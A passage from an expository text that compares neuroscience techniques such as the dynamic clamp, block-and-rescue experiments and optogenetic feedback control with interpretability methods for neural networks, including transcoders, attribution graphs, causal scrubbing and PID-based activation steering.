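A substitute can also match the original on one measure and differ from it on another. Pfeiffer, Barreda Tomás and colleagues (2022), in *A dynamic clamp protocol to artificially modify cell capacitance*, used the dynamic clamp to imitate a change in capacitance, the membrane's capacity to store charge, which determines how fast the voltage responds to a current. In a simulation, they could compare the imitation with a model neuron whose capacitance really did differ from its normal value of 150 picofarads.

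| Capacitance | Measure | Really changed | Imitated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 pF | Firing rate | 34.9 Hz | 34.3 Hz |
| 90 pF | Spike height | 45.7 mV | 55.0 mV |
| 90 pF | Spike width | 0.30 ms | 0.30 ms |
| 210 pF | Firing rate | 17.8 Hz | 18.9 Hz |
| 210 pF | Spike height | 21.4 mV | 20.1 mV |
| 210 pF | Spike width | 0.48 ms | 0.48 ms |

At 90 pF, the imitation reproduced the firing rate and spike width almost exactly but made the spikes 9 mV too tall. At 20,000 cycles a second, the simulated clamp was too slow to follow the fast sodium current. Running it at 100,000 cycles a second greatly reduced the error.

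### Blocking a current and putting it back

Matching tests show that two conductances have similar effects, but not whether the behaviour under study depends on either. A block-and-rescue experiment also tests this dependence. Prinz and colleagues describe one by Ma and Koester (1996) on a neuron called R20 in the sea slug *Aplysia*. When this neuron fires seven times a second, its spikes start narrow and gradually broaden. Ma and Koester used drugs to block two potassium currents, the A-type current and the delayed rectifier. Potassium currents help to end each spike, so under the drugs even the first spikes were broad, and the gradual broadening disappeared. It returned when they added simulated versions of both currents with the drugs still present.

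If the drugs had stopped the broadening by damaging something else, adding two potassium currents would probably not have restored it, so side effects of the drugs are a less likely explanation.

In another cell, Ma and Koester left the real currents intact and subtracted simulated ones. This only partly reproduced the drugs' effect. Subtraction has to be more accurate than rescue. If a simulated current is 20 per cent too small, a rescued cell has 80 per cent of its normal current and may behave almost normally, but after subtraction a cell still has 20 per cent of the current when it should have none.

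Kettlewell, Saxena and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic clamping human and rabbit atrial calcium current*, replaced a calcium current in heart cells with a simulated one. This current sustains the plateau, the phase of the action potential when the voltage stays high. They fitted the simulated current to recordings of the real one, then tested it in an electronic circuit to check that it responded to voltage steps much as the real current had. In rabbit cells, the drug nifedipine removed much of the plateau and the simulated current fully restored it, but the very end of the action potential did not return to normal.

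A rescue is harder to interpret when the drug leaves some of the original current. Nifedipine blocked 91 per cent of the calcium current in human cells but only 68 per cent in rabbit cells. The experimenters then added 15 nanosiemens of conductance to the rabbit cells, the average for an untreated rabbit cell, so by these figures the rescued cells had about 132 per cent of their usual conductance. A network researcher can avoid this problem because a program can remove a component's output entirely.

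### Versions that ought to fail

A rescue means little if almost any potassium current would have produced it. Lien and Jonas (2003), in *Kv3 potassium conductance is necessary and kinetically optimized for high-frequency action potential*, generation, tested altered versions of the substitute. Kv3 channels are potassium channels found in certain inhibitory neurons of the hippocampus that can fire very fast. Blocking the channels broadened the spikes and slowed the firing, and an artificial Kv3 conductance restored the original pattern. Here, subtracting the conductance did mimic the block. Lien and Jonas then changed one property of the artificial channel at a time:

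- *Closing speed.* The firing rate was highest when the channels closed slightly faster than real ones do. It fell if they closed much faster or more slowly.
- *Activation threshold.* Channels that opened at a lower voltage reduced the firing rate, because the neuron's firing slowed during the stimulus.
- *Inactivation.* Channels that shut down during use also reduced the firing rate, because the spikes broadened when the neuron fired fast.

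Lowering the threshold and adding inactivation affect the timing and width of the spikes differently, but they would look alike to someone who measured only the average firing rate.

Researchers can also alter a substitute to learn which errors in it matter most. The heart's calcium channels open as the voltage rises and then gradually inactivate. When Kettlewell and colleagues shifted the opening voltages of the simulated channels by 15 mV, 9 of 17 human cells produced early afterdepolarisations, abnormal rises in voltage that can disturb the heartbeat. The same shift in the inactivation voltages produced none in 18 cells.

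### Circuits of real and simulated neurons

The dynamic clamp can also connect a living neuron to a simulated one to make a hybrid circuit. In *Feedback inhibition controls spike transfer in hybrid thalamic circuits*, Le Masson and colleagues (2002) rebuilt part of the pathway from the eye to the cortex. An electronic circuit that imitated a retinal cell excited a real relay cell from the thalamus. The relay cell excited a digital model of another cell, which inhibited the relay cell in return.

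This hybrid produced spindles, the waxing and waning rhythm of the sleeping thalamus. The experimenters could set the strength of the inhibition, which would be difficult with two living cells. Above a critical strength, the circuit tended to oscillate and the relay cell's spikes no longer followed the retinal input closely. Weaker inhibition, or the arousal chemical noradrenaline, strengthened the correlation between the spikes and the input.

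Prinz and colleagues value hybrid circuits because researchers can control the parts they can model well and leave the more complicated parts real. The spindles show that the simulated cells could produce this rhythm when connected to a living neuron. They are weaker evidence that living cells follow the same equations, since another model might have produced the rhythm too.

Connecting a simulated neuron to a real one can also reveal what the simulation lacks. Thounaojam, Cui and colleagues (2014), in *Slow Noise in the Period of a Biological Oscillator Underlies Gradual Trends*, built 35 hybrid circuits, each from one *Aplysia* neuron and one simulated neuron that inhibited each other. They set the simulated neuron to fire at a similar rate to the real one. Most pairs switched between firing with fixed relative timing and drifting out of step. A noise model that drew new random variation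 for each cycle could not explain both this switching and the neurons' responses to single inputs. A model in which the real neuron's period wandered slowly, so that each cycle resembled the one before, could explain both. A substitute with the right average rate and amount of variation could therefore still behave wrongly in a circuit.

### The wrong place and the missing chemistry

As described earlier, the dynamic clamp injects current at only one point and doesn't reproduce chemical effects. An experimenter who checks only the voltage at the electrode may miss both limits.

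Suppose a neuron consists of a cell body and a dendrite, a branch that receives input. Each has a leak conductance of 10 nanosiemens with a reversal potential of −65 mV, and a conductance of 10 nanosiemens connects them. A synapse with a reversal potential of 0 mV opens on the dendrite, and the experimenter tries to imitate it through an electrode in the cell body.

| Conductance | Voltage in the cell body | Voltage in the dendrite |
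|---|---|---|
| Real synapse on the dendrite, 10 nanosiemens | −52 mV | −39 mV |
| Simulated in the cell body, 10 nanosiemens | −39 mV | −52 mV |
| Simulated in the cell body, 3.75 nanosiemens | −52 mV | −58.5 mV |

The smaller simulated conductance matches the real synapse perfectly at the electrode but leaves the dendrite's voltage almost 20 mV too low, so any voltage-sensitive channels there would respond differently. As remedies, Prinz and colleagues mention injecting the current into the dendrite or including the dendrite's electrical effects in the equations.

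The heart-cell experiment showed the chemical problem directly, because Kettlewell and colleagues also measured calcium inside the cells. Nifedipine sharply reduced the rise in calcium that accompanies each beat. The artificial current restored the plateau but had no effect on the calcium, because other ions carry most of the electrode's current.

The chemical effects that a simulated current lacks can also change the voltage. Subtracting the simulated current in cells without nifedipine left the calcium signal intact, and the action potential ended in a long tail that did not appear with the drug. In computer models, the tail came from a protein that produces an inward current as it exports calcium from the cell in exchange for sodium. Subtracting the current in this way is useful for separating the electrical effects of a calcium current from its chemical ones.

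### Why a rescue does not identify the mechanism

A successful rescue shows that the artificial component can produce the behaviour in that cell under the conditions tested, but the original may have produced it differently. Lien and Jonas found that artificial Kv3 channels even induced fast spiking in pyramidal neurons, a different class of cell. A component can thus be sufficient for a behaviour in a cell that does not ordinarily use it that way.

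Biologists use the term *degeneracy* for cases in which different mechanisms produce the same result. In *Using dynamic clamp to quantify pathological changes in the excitability of primary somatosensory neurons*, Takkala and Prescott (2018) studied cells that carry signals from the skin and muscles. These cells usually respond to a steady current with a brief burst of activity, but can switch to repeated firing in chronic pain. Changes in many different channels can cause the switch. Takkala and Prescott caused it by adding a virtual sodium conductance, and used the smallest amount needed to measure how close a neuron was to switching. They did not conclude that the corresponding channel causes the switch in patients. Chemicals released in inflammation reduced the amount needed, but lowering the neuron's voltage alone did not change it.

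### Transcoders as substitute layers

Language model researchers often want to replace an MLP, because its many neurons are active together and each responds nonlinearly to its input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored a substitute called a transcoder in 2024. This is a wider layer, trained to produce the same output as the MLP from the same input while using only a few of its units at a time. For an input h, it computes

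f = ReLU(Uh + b)

output = Df + c

Each entry of f is the strength of one feature. U determines what the features respond to, D determines what they add to the output, and b and c are constants. A transcoder replaces the computation between two points in the model, whereas a sparse autoencoder works at one point.

A transcoder makes it easier to trace how one feature affects another. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a path through the original MLP depends on the input, while part of a path through a transcoder can be read from the transcoder's weights. It cautions that good scores on such tasks do not identify the model's own features unless further conditions hold.

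In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The resulting *replacement model* keeps the original attention heads. With ten million features, its most likely next token matched the original's on about 50 per cent of test prompts. The researchers left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80 per cent confident, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.

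Errors can build up from layer to layer. As a rough guide, if each of the 17 MLP replacements independently preserved the top token 96 per cent of the time, all of them together would preserve it only 50 per cent of the time. A further problem is that each transcoder was trained on activations from the original model but receives slightly different ones once other substitutes are in place.

An epilepsy experiment suggests how to separate these effects. In *Activity Clamp Provides Insights into Paradoxical Effects of the Anti-Seizure Drug Carbamazepine*, Morris, Leite and colleagues (2017) recorded the synaptic input to neurons during seizure-like activity and replayed it into isolated neurons, with and without the drug. Since the input was identical, any difference had to come from the neuron's own response. The drug made the second spike in each burst less reliable, an effect that ordinary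 steps and ramps of current did not reveal. A network researcher can likewise feed each transcoder activations recorded from the original model, then let all the transcoders run together. The size of any drop in score in the combined run would show how much the altered inputs matter.

How closely a replacement matches the original varies between studies. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched the original on 98.7 per cent of tokens. The paper concludes that a poor replacement can't be the reason it found no circuit of a certain type in that model. That conclusion is too strong, because two models can choose the same token through different computations. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs in an image generator. The pictures kept their composition, objects and style but lost textures, small objects and sharp edges, so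 such a replacement is better suited to explaining layout than fine detail.

### Attribution graphs and their validation

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a *local replacement model*. They add the stored error terms described earlier and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values for that prompt. The local model then reproduces the original output exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match holds only for that input, because the error terms are specific to it.

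With those parts frozen, the features' direct effects on one another simply add up. The effect of feature s on feature t is

A = a × w

where a is the strength of s and w the total weight of the direct paths from s to t. If s has a strength of 2 and w is 1.5, then s adds 3 to the input of t. An *attribution graph* displays these effects as arrows leading from the prompt to the output. Ameisen and colleagues typically prune nine-tenths of the graph's nodes, which reduces the share of behaviour it explains by about 20 per cent.

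In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" connects to the answer through features that promote that word's first letter. "National" has little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing which tokens the attention heads attend to, which the graph doesn't explain because its attention patterns are frozen.

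Because the error terms guarantee that the local model's output matches the original model's, Ameisen and colleagues test the graph by intervening in the original model. They push its activations along one feature's direction, then check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. For the acronym, weakening the features for "Digital" should weaken those that promote a D and make "DAG" less likely. Across prompts, the results generally agreed with the graphs qualitatively, with some deviations.

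This test is more like a hybrid circuit than a rescue, because it checks predictions from a simulated part against a real system. It can detect a mechanism missing from the graph only if that mechanism makes one of the predictions wrong.

### Do transcoders learn what the MLP computes?

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested transcoders against a much simpler substitute that keeps only the MLP's most active neurons, about 50 at a time, and passes their combined output through a trained linear map. This substitute disturbed the model's predictions less than transcoders did, even though it reproduced the MLP's output less accurately. They conclude that some of what transcoders reproduce is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. The comparison is not quite even, because they trained the linear map partly on the model's predictions, while a transcoder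 normally learns to reproduce the MLP's output.

That objection does not apply to the evidence from Jacobians. A layer's Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the later layers of Gemma 3 4B, the most active neurons, without any trained correction, matched the full MLP's Jacobian at least as well as the transcoder did.

Slopes matter because a substitute can match the original's outputs on natural inputs and still respond wrongly to an intervention. Suppose the original computes 2x and the natural inputs are 1 and 3. A substitute that outputs 2 for inputs below 2 and 6 for all others matches it on both. But if an intervention raises the input from 1 to 1.5, the original's output rises from 2 to 3 while the substitute's stays at 2.

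Shabalin and Piotrowski also examined 13 public transcoders and found many features that closely copied a single MLP neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, these accounted for 58 to 83 per cent of all feature activity. The remaining features matched the MLP's slopes poorly and varied more when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start.

Transcoders did better at detecting specific phrases. In a test on 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases, compared with almost none for the best neuron. A transcoder can therefore be useful for detecting a concept even where it may not accurately describe how the MLP works.

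### Model stitching and causal scrubbing

Model stitching connects the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer, often a linear map. If the combined network performs nearly as well as the originals, the early layers supply information that the later ones can use. This resembles a hybrid circuit, with the connecting layer in place of the artificial synapse.

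The combined network can perform well even if the two original networks represent the world differently. If the later layers use only information about whether a picture contains a dog, they will work with early layers that also encode the breed, the coat and much else. The translating layer may also solve part of the task itself. Researchers can check for this by stitching in early layers with random weights, which should perform much worse.

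Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis about what a component contributes. The experimenter replaces the component's activation with its value from another input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. Suppose a model judges whether numbers are even, and the hypothesis is that one layer's output conveys only whether the number is even. If the hypothesis is correct, replacing the layer's output for 14 with its output for 38 should not change the model's answer.

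If the model's accuracy falls from 95 to 59 per cent on a task where guessing gives 50 per cent, the replacement has preserved only a fifth of the performance above chance, so the layer must carry other information that the model uses. A good score is harder to interpret. If the hypothesis were that the layer conveys the exact number, the researcher could replace its output for 14 only with another output for 14, and the test would always succeed.

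### A block-and-rescue protocol for a network

The heart-cell and potassium-channel experiments suggest a stricter test for a transcoder or any other trained substitute. The following protocol adapts those experiments and is not an established method in interpretability.

1. *Block.* Replace the component's output with its value from unrelated prompts and confirm that the behaviour deteriorates. If later layers compensate fully, there is nothing for the substitute to rescue, and the researcher has to block those layers too or choose another measure.
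2. *Rescue.* Insert the substitute's output instead, without stored error terms.
3. *Try wrong substitutes.* One control always supplies the component's average output. Another uses the real transcoder but shuffles which output vector belongs to which feature, so that the same number of features stay active but add the wrong things. As Lien and Jonas did, the researcher can also alter one property at a time.
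4. *Change the context.* Repeat the test on kinds of prompt that played no part in training or choosing the substitute, such as long conversations or another language.
5. *Compare later activations.* Measure how far they are from those in the original run, and divide by the same distance for the blocked run. A value near 0 means that the substitute has restored the later activations as well as the output.
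6. *Intervene in both versions.* Make the same change to an earlier layer in the original and rescued models, then compare the responses. This can expose a substitute with the right outputs and the wrong slopes.

The amount of rescue is

rescue = (S − B) / (O − B)

where O is the original model's score, B the blocked model's and S the score with the substitute. Suppose, with invented figures, that the original scores 90, the blocked model 50 and the rescued model 82. The rescue is 80 per cent, which sounds impressive. But if the average output alone raises the score to 70, a substitute that ignores the prompt achieves a rescue of 50 per cent. Only the remaining 30 points of the rescue depend on how the substitute responds to the prompt.

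If a substitute produces the correct output but different later activations, the result is like matching the voltage in the cell body while the dendrite stays 20 mV too low. The substitute may still be useful for predicting the model's answers, but it would be a poor guide to how the later layers produce them. In another context, the difference in activations might also change the output.

Another useful test uses the reconstruction error, which is the original component's output minus the substitute's. The researcher can replace the component's output with its average plus the error's variation from prompt to prompt. If the model does clearly better than with the average alone, the error contains information that the behaviour uses and the substitute has missed. A substitute can fail this test even after a nearly complete rescue, if the model carries the same information in both the part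 the substitute reproduces and the part it misses.

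## Using feedback to hold a variable at a target

Some variables in a nervous system change together because each affects the other. If an experimenter blocks the excitatory synapses in a network, the neurons fire less and therefore release less neurotransmitter. Any later change in the network could come from the lost transmission or from the reduced firing. Feedback can separate the two by holding one variable at a target while the other changes. Voltage clamp holds a cell's voltage fixed while its ion channels open and close, and optogenetics has extended the approach to the firing rate of whole populations.

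### A clamp for firing rate

Newman, Fong and colleagues (2015), in *Optogenetic feedback control of neural activity*, call their method the optoclamp. They grew rat cortical neurons on an array of 59 electrodes and gave them two light-sensitive proteins. Blue light excited the cells and yellow light inhibited them. A computer repeated three steps every few milliseconds:

1. *Measure.* Count the recorded neurons' spikes and average the count with earlier ones, over a window of about 2.5 seconds.
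2. *Compare.* Subtract the measured firing rate from the target to get the error.
3. *Adjust.* Set the light according to the current error and the error accumulated so far. If firing is too low, the blue flashes become brighter, longer and more frequent. If it is too high, the yellow light becomes stronger.

The clamp succeeded in 71 of 77 one-minute trials with targets from 0 to 10 spikes a second per neuron, with an average error of 0.14 spikes a second. Newman and colleagues then tested whether the feedback was necessary by recording the light from successful trials and replaying it to the same cultures. Firing became erratic because the cultures' excitability had changed since the recording. *A reconfigurable visual-programming library for real-time closed-loop cellular electrophysiology* similarly reports that the probability of a neuron responding to a pulse varied more during a replay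 than under feedback.

The method also worked in more than three-quarters of the neurons tested in the thalamus of anaesthetised rats. The light needed to hold different neurons at 16 spikes a second ranged from 0.66 to 22.92 milliwatts per square millimetre, so no single preset brightness would have suited them all. When the experimenters stopped adjusting the light halfway through a trial, the error roughly tripled.

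For experiments lasting hours, a simpler rule triggered a short blue flash whenever the accumulated error was above zero. In one culture, this held the firing rate at six of seven targets for 12 hours. The seventh, 6 spikes a second, failed after about seven hours because the flashes had reached their maximum rate.

### Which change triggers synaptic scaling?

When cortical neurons become less active for a day or more, their excitatory synapses grow stronger. Neuroscientists call this synaptic scaling, and many thought that a neuron triggers it when it detects a drop in its own firing. But the synapses might instead respond directly to a lack of neurotransmitter. Most fast excitatory signals in the cortex act through AMPA receptors, which respond to the neurotransmitter glutamate.

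Fong, Newman and colleagues (2015) first tested two drugs in *Upward synaptic scaling is dependent on neurotransmission rather than spiking*. Tetrodotoxin (TTX) stopped almost all spikes, while CNQX blocked AMPA receptors and left firing at 46 per cent of its earlier level. Synapses strengthened by similar amounts, 47 per cent with TTX and 43 per cent with CNQX. This suggests that the fall in firing did not cause the strengthening, but it might also be that any large fall in firing strengthens synapses as much as possible.

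They then blocked the receptors for 24 hours while using light to hold each culture at the firing rate it had before the drug. Firing averaged 100.2 per cent of its earlier level. Afterwards they washed out the drug and measured the small currents produced by spontaneous releases of neurotransmitter:

| Treatment | AMPA transmission | Firing | Average synaptic current |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Normal | Normal | 12.6 pA |
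| CNQX | Blocked | Reduced | 17.4 pA |
| CNQX and light | Blocked | Normal | 17.4 pA |

Restoring the firing made no difference, so scaling does not require a fall in firing. Fong and colleagues also tried the reverse, stopping the spikes with TTX and adding cyclothiazide, a drug that boosts the small AMPA currents that remain. The average synaptic current was 15.5 picoamperes, compared with 18.8 under TTX alone and 12.8 in untreated cultures. Partly restoring transmission therefore prevented just over half of the scaling, even though the neurons were still silent.

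These results do not fully settle where the trigger acts. The drugs reached the whole culture, so the important receptors could be on glia, the supporting cells, rather than on neurons. AMPA receptors did accumulate in an earlier experiment that blocked spikes only at the cell bodies of individual neurons, and Fong and colleagues could not say precisely why their findings differed.

Inhibitory synapses followed a different rule, in which the fall in firing triggered the change in strength. Gonzalez-Islas, Sabra and colleagues (2024), in *GABAergic synaptic scaling is triggered by changes in spiking activity*, found that blocking AMPA receptors roughly halved the strength of synapses that use GABA, but that these synapses kept their normal strength when light restored the firing rate despite the block.

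The finding that light-driven spikes prevented scaling at inhibitory synapses also makes the 2015 result more convincing. It is evidence against the possibility that excitatory synapses scaled up because neurons do not register such spikes as normal activity. The comparison is imperfect, because Gonzalez-Islas and colleagues used mouse neurons and half the dose of CNQX, and bursts of firing stayed less frequent than normal for at least the first three hours.

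### The control signal as a measurement

The effort needed to hold a variable steady reveals what is pushing it away from the target, as the injected current does in voltage clamp. Wallach (2013), in *The response clamp*, extends this reasoning to the probability that a neuron responds to a pulse. As the pulse strength x increases, the probability rises along an S-shaped curve:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − θ)/σ))

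Here θ is the threshold, the pulse strength at which the neuron responds half the time, and σ describes how gradually P rises with x. If a controller keeps adjusting x to hold P at 50 per cent, x must equal θ. The record of pulse strengths is therefore a record of the threshold, which the experimenter cannot observe directly.

Two controllers that take turns, one holding the probability at 25 per cent and the other at 75 per cent, reveal both quantities:

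θ = (x₇₅ + x₂₅) / 2 and σ = (x₇₅ − x₂₅) / ln 9

Suppose the controllers need pulses of 478 and 522 mV. The threshold is then 500 mV and σ is 20 mV. If an hour later they need 560 and 626 mV, the threshold has risen to 593 mV and σ to 30 mV. The neuron has become harder to excite and less predictable, but it still responds to half of all the pulses, so counting responses alone would not reveal the change. Wallach found that the threshold and σ tended to rise and fall together in an isolated neuron recorded for an hour.

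The light in the optoclamp can serve the same purpose. When the experimenters moved a rat's whisker ten times a second, the controller lowered the light from 8.4 to 4.9 milliwatts per square millimetre to hold the thalamic firing rate steady. The drop shows how much light the whisker movement replaced. But the control signal combines every influence on the variable, including faults in the equipment. Newman and colleagues note that light-sensitive proteins can become less responsive under prolonged light, which would raise the light required even if the neurons had not changed.

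### Holding activity steady instead of silencing it

Silencing a population also removes the steady input that other areas may need, as in the muscimol experiments on songbirds. Holding the population at its usual firing rate keeps the average input and removes only the changes in it. If a behaviour fails when the population is silent but survives when its rate is constant, the population may only be supplying the steady input that other areas need to work.

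However, the test can miss changes in individual neurons that leave the average constant. Two neurons that each fire 5 times a second have the same average as one that fires 10 times a second and one that is silent. The clamp can also fail to cancel fast changes. In the rats, whisker movements still produced precisely timed spikes because the movements affected firing over about 18 milliseconds, while the light affected it over about 460. Newman and colleagues wanted this result because they aimed to control background firing without distorting sensory signals, but it would be a flaw in a test of whether a behaviour needs information from the thalamus.

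### Delay, instability and variables left free

A controller that reacts to old measurements can create the variation it is meant to remove. Suppose a variable is 4 units away from its target and the controller subtracts the whole measured error at each step. With an up-to-date measurement, the error disappears in one step. If the measurement is one step old, the error cycles through 4, 4, 0, −4, −4, 0 indefinitely, because the controller keeps correcting errors that have already changed. Subtracting only a quarter of the old error gives 4, 4, 3, 2, 1.25, 0.75, which is slower but stable.

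In the optoclamp, part of the delay comes from averaging spikes over time. Doubling the averaging window from 0.8 to 1.6 seconds in the rats raised the error by 57 per cent, and shortening it to 0.16 seconds lowered the error by 47 per cent. But in the cultures, windows shorter than about half a second made the clamp unstable. Stability also depended on the neurons' own dynamics. When a drug blocked inhibition in one culture, the controller began to oscillate and reached only two of its targets.

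Even a stable clamp controls only the variable it measures. Newman and colleagues held a culture at the same firing rate with several patterns of light. Compared with ordinary flashes, continuous light made the neurons' spikes 41 per cent more synchronous, and a random sequence of flashes made them 18 per cent less synchronous. An experimenter who looked only at the firing rate would have missed these differences. Fong and colleagues therefore also checked that the frequency and shape of bursts were normal during their 24-hour clamp, and showed separately that light-evoked bursts let a normal amount of calcium into the cells.

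An experimenter can also hold a second variable at a target, but the system may not allow every combination of targets. *Controlling neural network responsiveness* describes holding both the probability and the delay of a network's responses. Making responses both likely and late is very difficult, because the stimuli that make a response likely also make it early.

### Proportional, integral and derivative control

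Researchers have begun to use these methods to steer neural networks. The most common controller adds up three terms. For example, suppose an activation's projection on some direction starts at 0, keeps 80 per cent of its value from one step (such as a layer or token) to the next, and has a target of 10.

- *Proportional control* pushes by a multiple of the current error, here 0.3.
- *Integral control* adds a multiple of the sum of all errors so far, here 0.2.
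- *Derivative control* adds a multiple of the latest change in the error, so it weakens the push when the error is shrinking fast.

| Step | Proportional only | Proportional and integral |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 10.6 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 10.1 |

Proportional control settles at 6, where the error of 4 produces a push of 1.2, just enough to replace the 20 per cent lost at each step. The integral term removes this offset because the sum of past errors keeps growing as long as the projection is below its target. But by the time the projection reaches 10, the sum is too large, so the projection overshoots. Derivative control often reduces overshoot, but here a derivative gain of 0.3 raises the peak slightly, to 11.8, because the slower approach gives the sum more time to grow.

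A fixed push of 2 would also hold the projection at 10. But if another prompt makes the network keep only 70 per cent of the projection at each step, the same push leaves it at 6.7. Proportional and integral control together increase the push to 3 and still reach 10. The final push equals the amount of the projection that the network loses at each step.

### PID steering and its training averages

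*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* applies all three terms across a model's layers. The error at layer k, called r(k), is the average activation on prompts that have the desired property minus the average on prompts that do not. The steering vector for that layer is

u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i (r(0) + … + r(k−1)) + K_d (r(k) − r(k−1))

where the three K values are the gains. Common methods such as adding a vector and directional ablation correspond to proportional control alone. The paper proves that they leave an offset when something keeps pushing the average activation away from the target. The integral term cancels the part of this disturbance that steering can counteract through the layer, and the rest remains. In a randomly initialised network with 150 layers, proportional control left an offset, adding the integral term removed it after a large overshoot, and the derivative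 term made the overshoot smaller. Most language models have far fewer layers in which an overshoot could settle.

The main practical test used 1,000 prompts that can lead a model to write toxic text. A classifier judged the following percentages of the outputs to be toxic:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.17% | 5.80% |
| Proportional steering, layer by layer | 0.68% | 1.21% |
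| PID steering | 0.51% | 0.72% |

Most of the improvement came from proportional steering. The additional gain from PID steering was smaller than the variation between runs in Gemma and about equal to it in Llama. PID steering lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 1.8 points in Gemma and 0.8 in Llama. In an image generator, it produced a stronger cyberpunk or steampunk style than proportional steering at medium strengths, but the pictures matched their descriptions slightly less well.

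This probably does not count as closed-loop control in the neuroscientists' sense. In the layer-by-layer version, the researchers steer the training prompts at one layer, measure the average activation at the next, and calculate the next vector from the remaining error. They use feedback to build the vectors, but the finished vectors are not adjusted in response to measurements from a new prompt, so the finished method is open loop. In another version, the averages come entirely from unsteered runs, so there is no feedback at any stage.

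Using the finished vectors is like replaying recorded light to a culture. The replay would be exact if the network received the same prompt again, but new prompts differ. Suppose the target is 6, and the projection is 1 for half of the prompts and 5 for the other half. The average error is 3, and adding 3 to every projection gives 4 and 8, so the average is on target but every prompt is off by 2. The proofs concern this average error, so they do not guarantee that steering brings any particular prompt to its target.

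### Feedback while a model is writing

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, do use measurements from the current run. Their method keeps the steering vector and its strength fixed and decides which tokens to steer, within a budget such as half of all tokens. At each token, the program measures the projection on the steering direction and calculates how far it falls short of a target. It then steers with probability

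p = p₀ + κ_p e + κ_i ē

where e is the current error, ē a running average of recent errors, p₀ a base probability and the two κ values gains. With a base probability of 0.5, both gains at 0.2, a current error of 1 and an average error of 0.5, the chance of steering is 80 per cent. Because each token affects the ones after it, the loop is closed.

They proved that the loop is stable for a range of gains, using a simplified model in which the projection responds linearly to steering. The projection still settles away from the target. Suppose half of the projection carries over to the next token, each steered token raises the next projection by 1, the target is 1 and the base probability of steering is 0.2. Without steering, the projection would settle at 0. With κ_p at 0.2 and no integral term, it settles 0.43 below the target, and setting κ_i to 0.3 reduces the gap to 0.30. The integral term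 doesn't close the gap completely because it is a running average, which discounts old errors and so stops growing when the error is constant.

Eshraghi and colleagues tested the method on two models, steering away from toxicity or towards fear or sadness. At the smallest budgets, it changed the writing two to three times as much as steering randomly chosen tokens. When they steered half the tokens away from toxicity, perplexity was 23.9, compared with 30.2 for random tokens and 23.0 without steering. But a simpler rule, which steers whenever the current projection is low and ignores earlier tokens, did nearly as well, with a perplexity of 24.5. Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing tokens that need steering. Memory of earlier errors helped most when the budget was small.

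### Feedback through a robot

The loop can also pass through the outside world. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) steered OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. They chose ten neurons whose outputs promoted words related to motion and set them all to the same strength. A PID controller recalculated that strength at every timestep from the measured height or speed of the robot's hand. Like the optoclamp, this is closed loop because the measurements come from the run that the controller is changing.

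In the speed test, the target was 30 centimetres a second. These are averages over four sets of simulated tasks:

| Method | Average speed (cm/s) | Excess over 20 cm/s when moving fast | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 14.2 | 3.0 | 71% |
| Fixed strength of 20 | 12.3 | 4.2 | 2% |
| PID control | 14.3 | 3.0 | 73% |

On these figures, PID control barely steered the robot, which would explain why the robot still completed its tasks. The height test had the same problem. Babu and colleagues present PID control as a better balance between steering and completing the task, but Newman and colleagues would have counted such weak steering as a failure, since they required the firing rate to stay close to its target.

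A different set of tasks gave better evidence. PID control raised the average speed from 16.9 to 18.9 centimetres a second, and the success rate rose from 40 to 46 per cent. A controller trained by reinforcement learning did better on both measures, but its training also rewarded it for completing the task, so we cannot credit its success rate to feedback on speed alone.

### When a network needs feedback

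Later layers cannot affect earlier ones within a forward pass, so one way to build a loop is to measure the projection at each layer and correct it before the next layer runs. Capping activations at several neighbouring layers, as in *The Assistant Axis*, works this way. A loop can also run across generated tokens or through an environment that responds to the model's actions.

Delay matters less across a network's layers than in a neuron, because the program supplying the feedback can pause the network between layers. Delay matters more across tokens, because some variables take many tokens to measure. The program can read a projection immediately, but it may need a whole sentence to judge whether the text is polite, much as the optoclamp needs time to estimate a firing rate. If the network controls a robot, the robot also keeps moving while the program calculates.

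A researcher who can write to the variable directly doesn't need feedback, because overwriting a projection sets it exactly to the target. Feedback becomes useful when the variable, such as the probability of an answer or the tone of a paragraph, depends on later computation. Even then, if the weights are fixed, the researcher can often avoid adjusting the intervention during a run by rerunning the same prompt and changing the steering strength each time until the variable reaches its target.

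This suggests a counterpart to the response clamp, in which the researcher could search, for each prompt, for the steering strength that makes a model equally likely to give two answers. If one prompt needs a strength of 2 and another needs 9, the second is much harder to shift, even if an ordinary test at 10 changes the answer to both. The strengths needed to give one answer a probability of 25 and 75 per cent would show how sharply the answer changes. The researcher should test the whole range of strengths first, because if the probability rises and falls more than once as steering gets stronger, several strengths may give the same probability.

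### Freezing activations and patching paths

Researchers can also separate linked variables in a network by freezing activations, which means holding them at their values from an earlier run. Suppose component A affects the output both directly and through a later component B. If the researcher changes A but holds B at its value from the unaltered run, any change in the output is A's direct effect. Fong and colleagues did something similar when they blocked transmission and held each culture at its earlier firing rate.

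Path patching is a more selective version. The researcher gives B the value it would have had if A had changed, while the rest of the network still receives the original A. This isolates the effect of A that passes through B.

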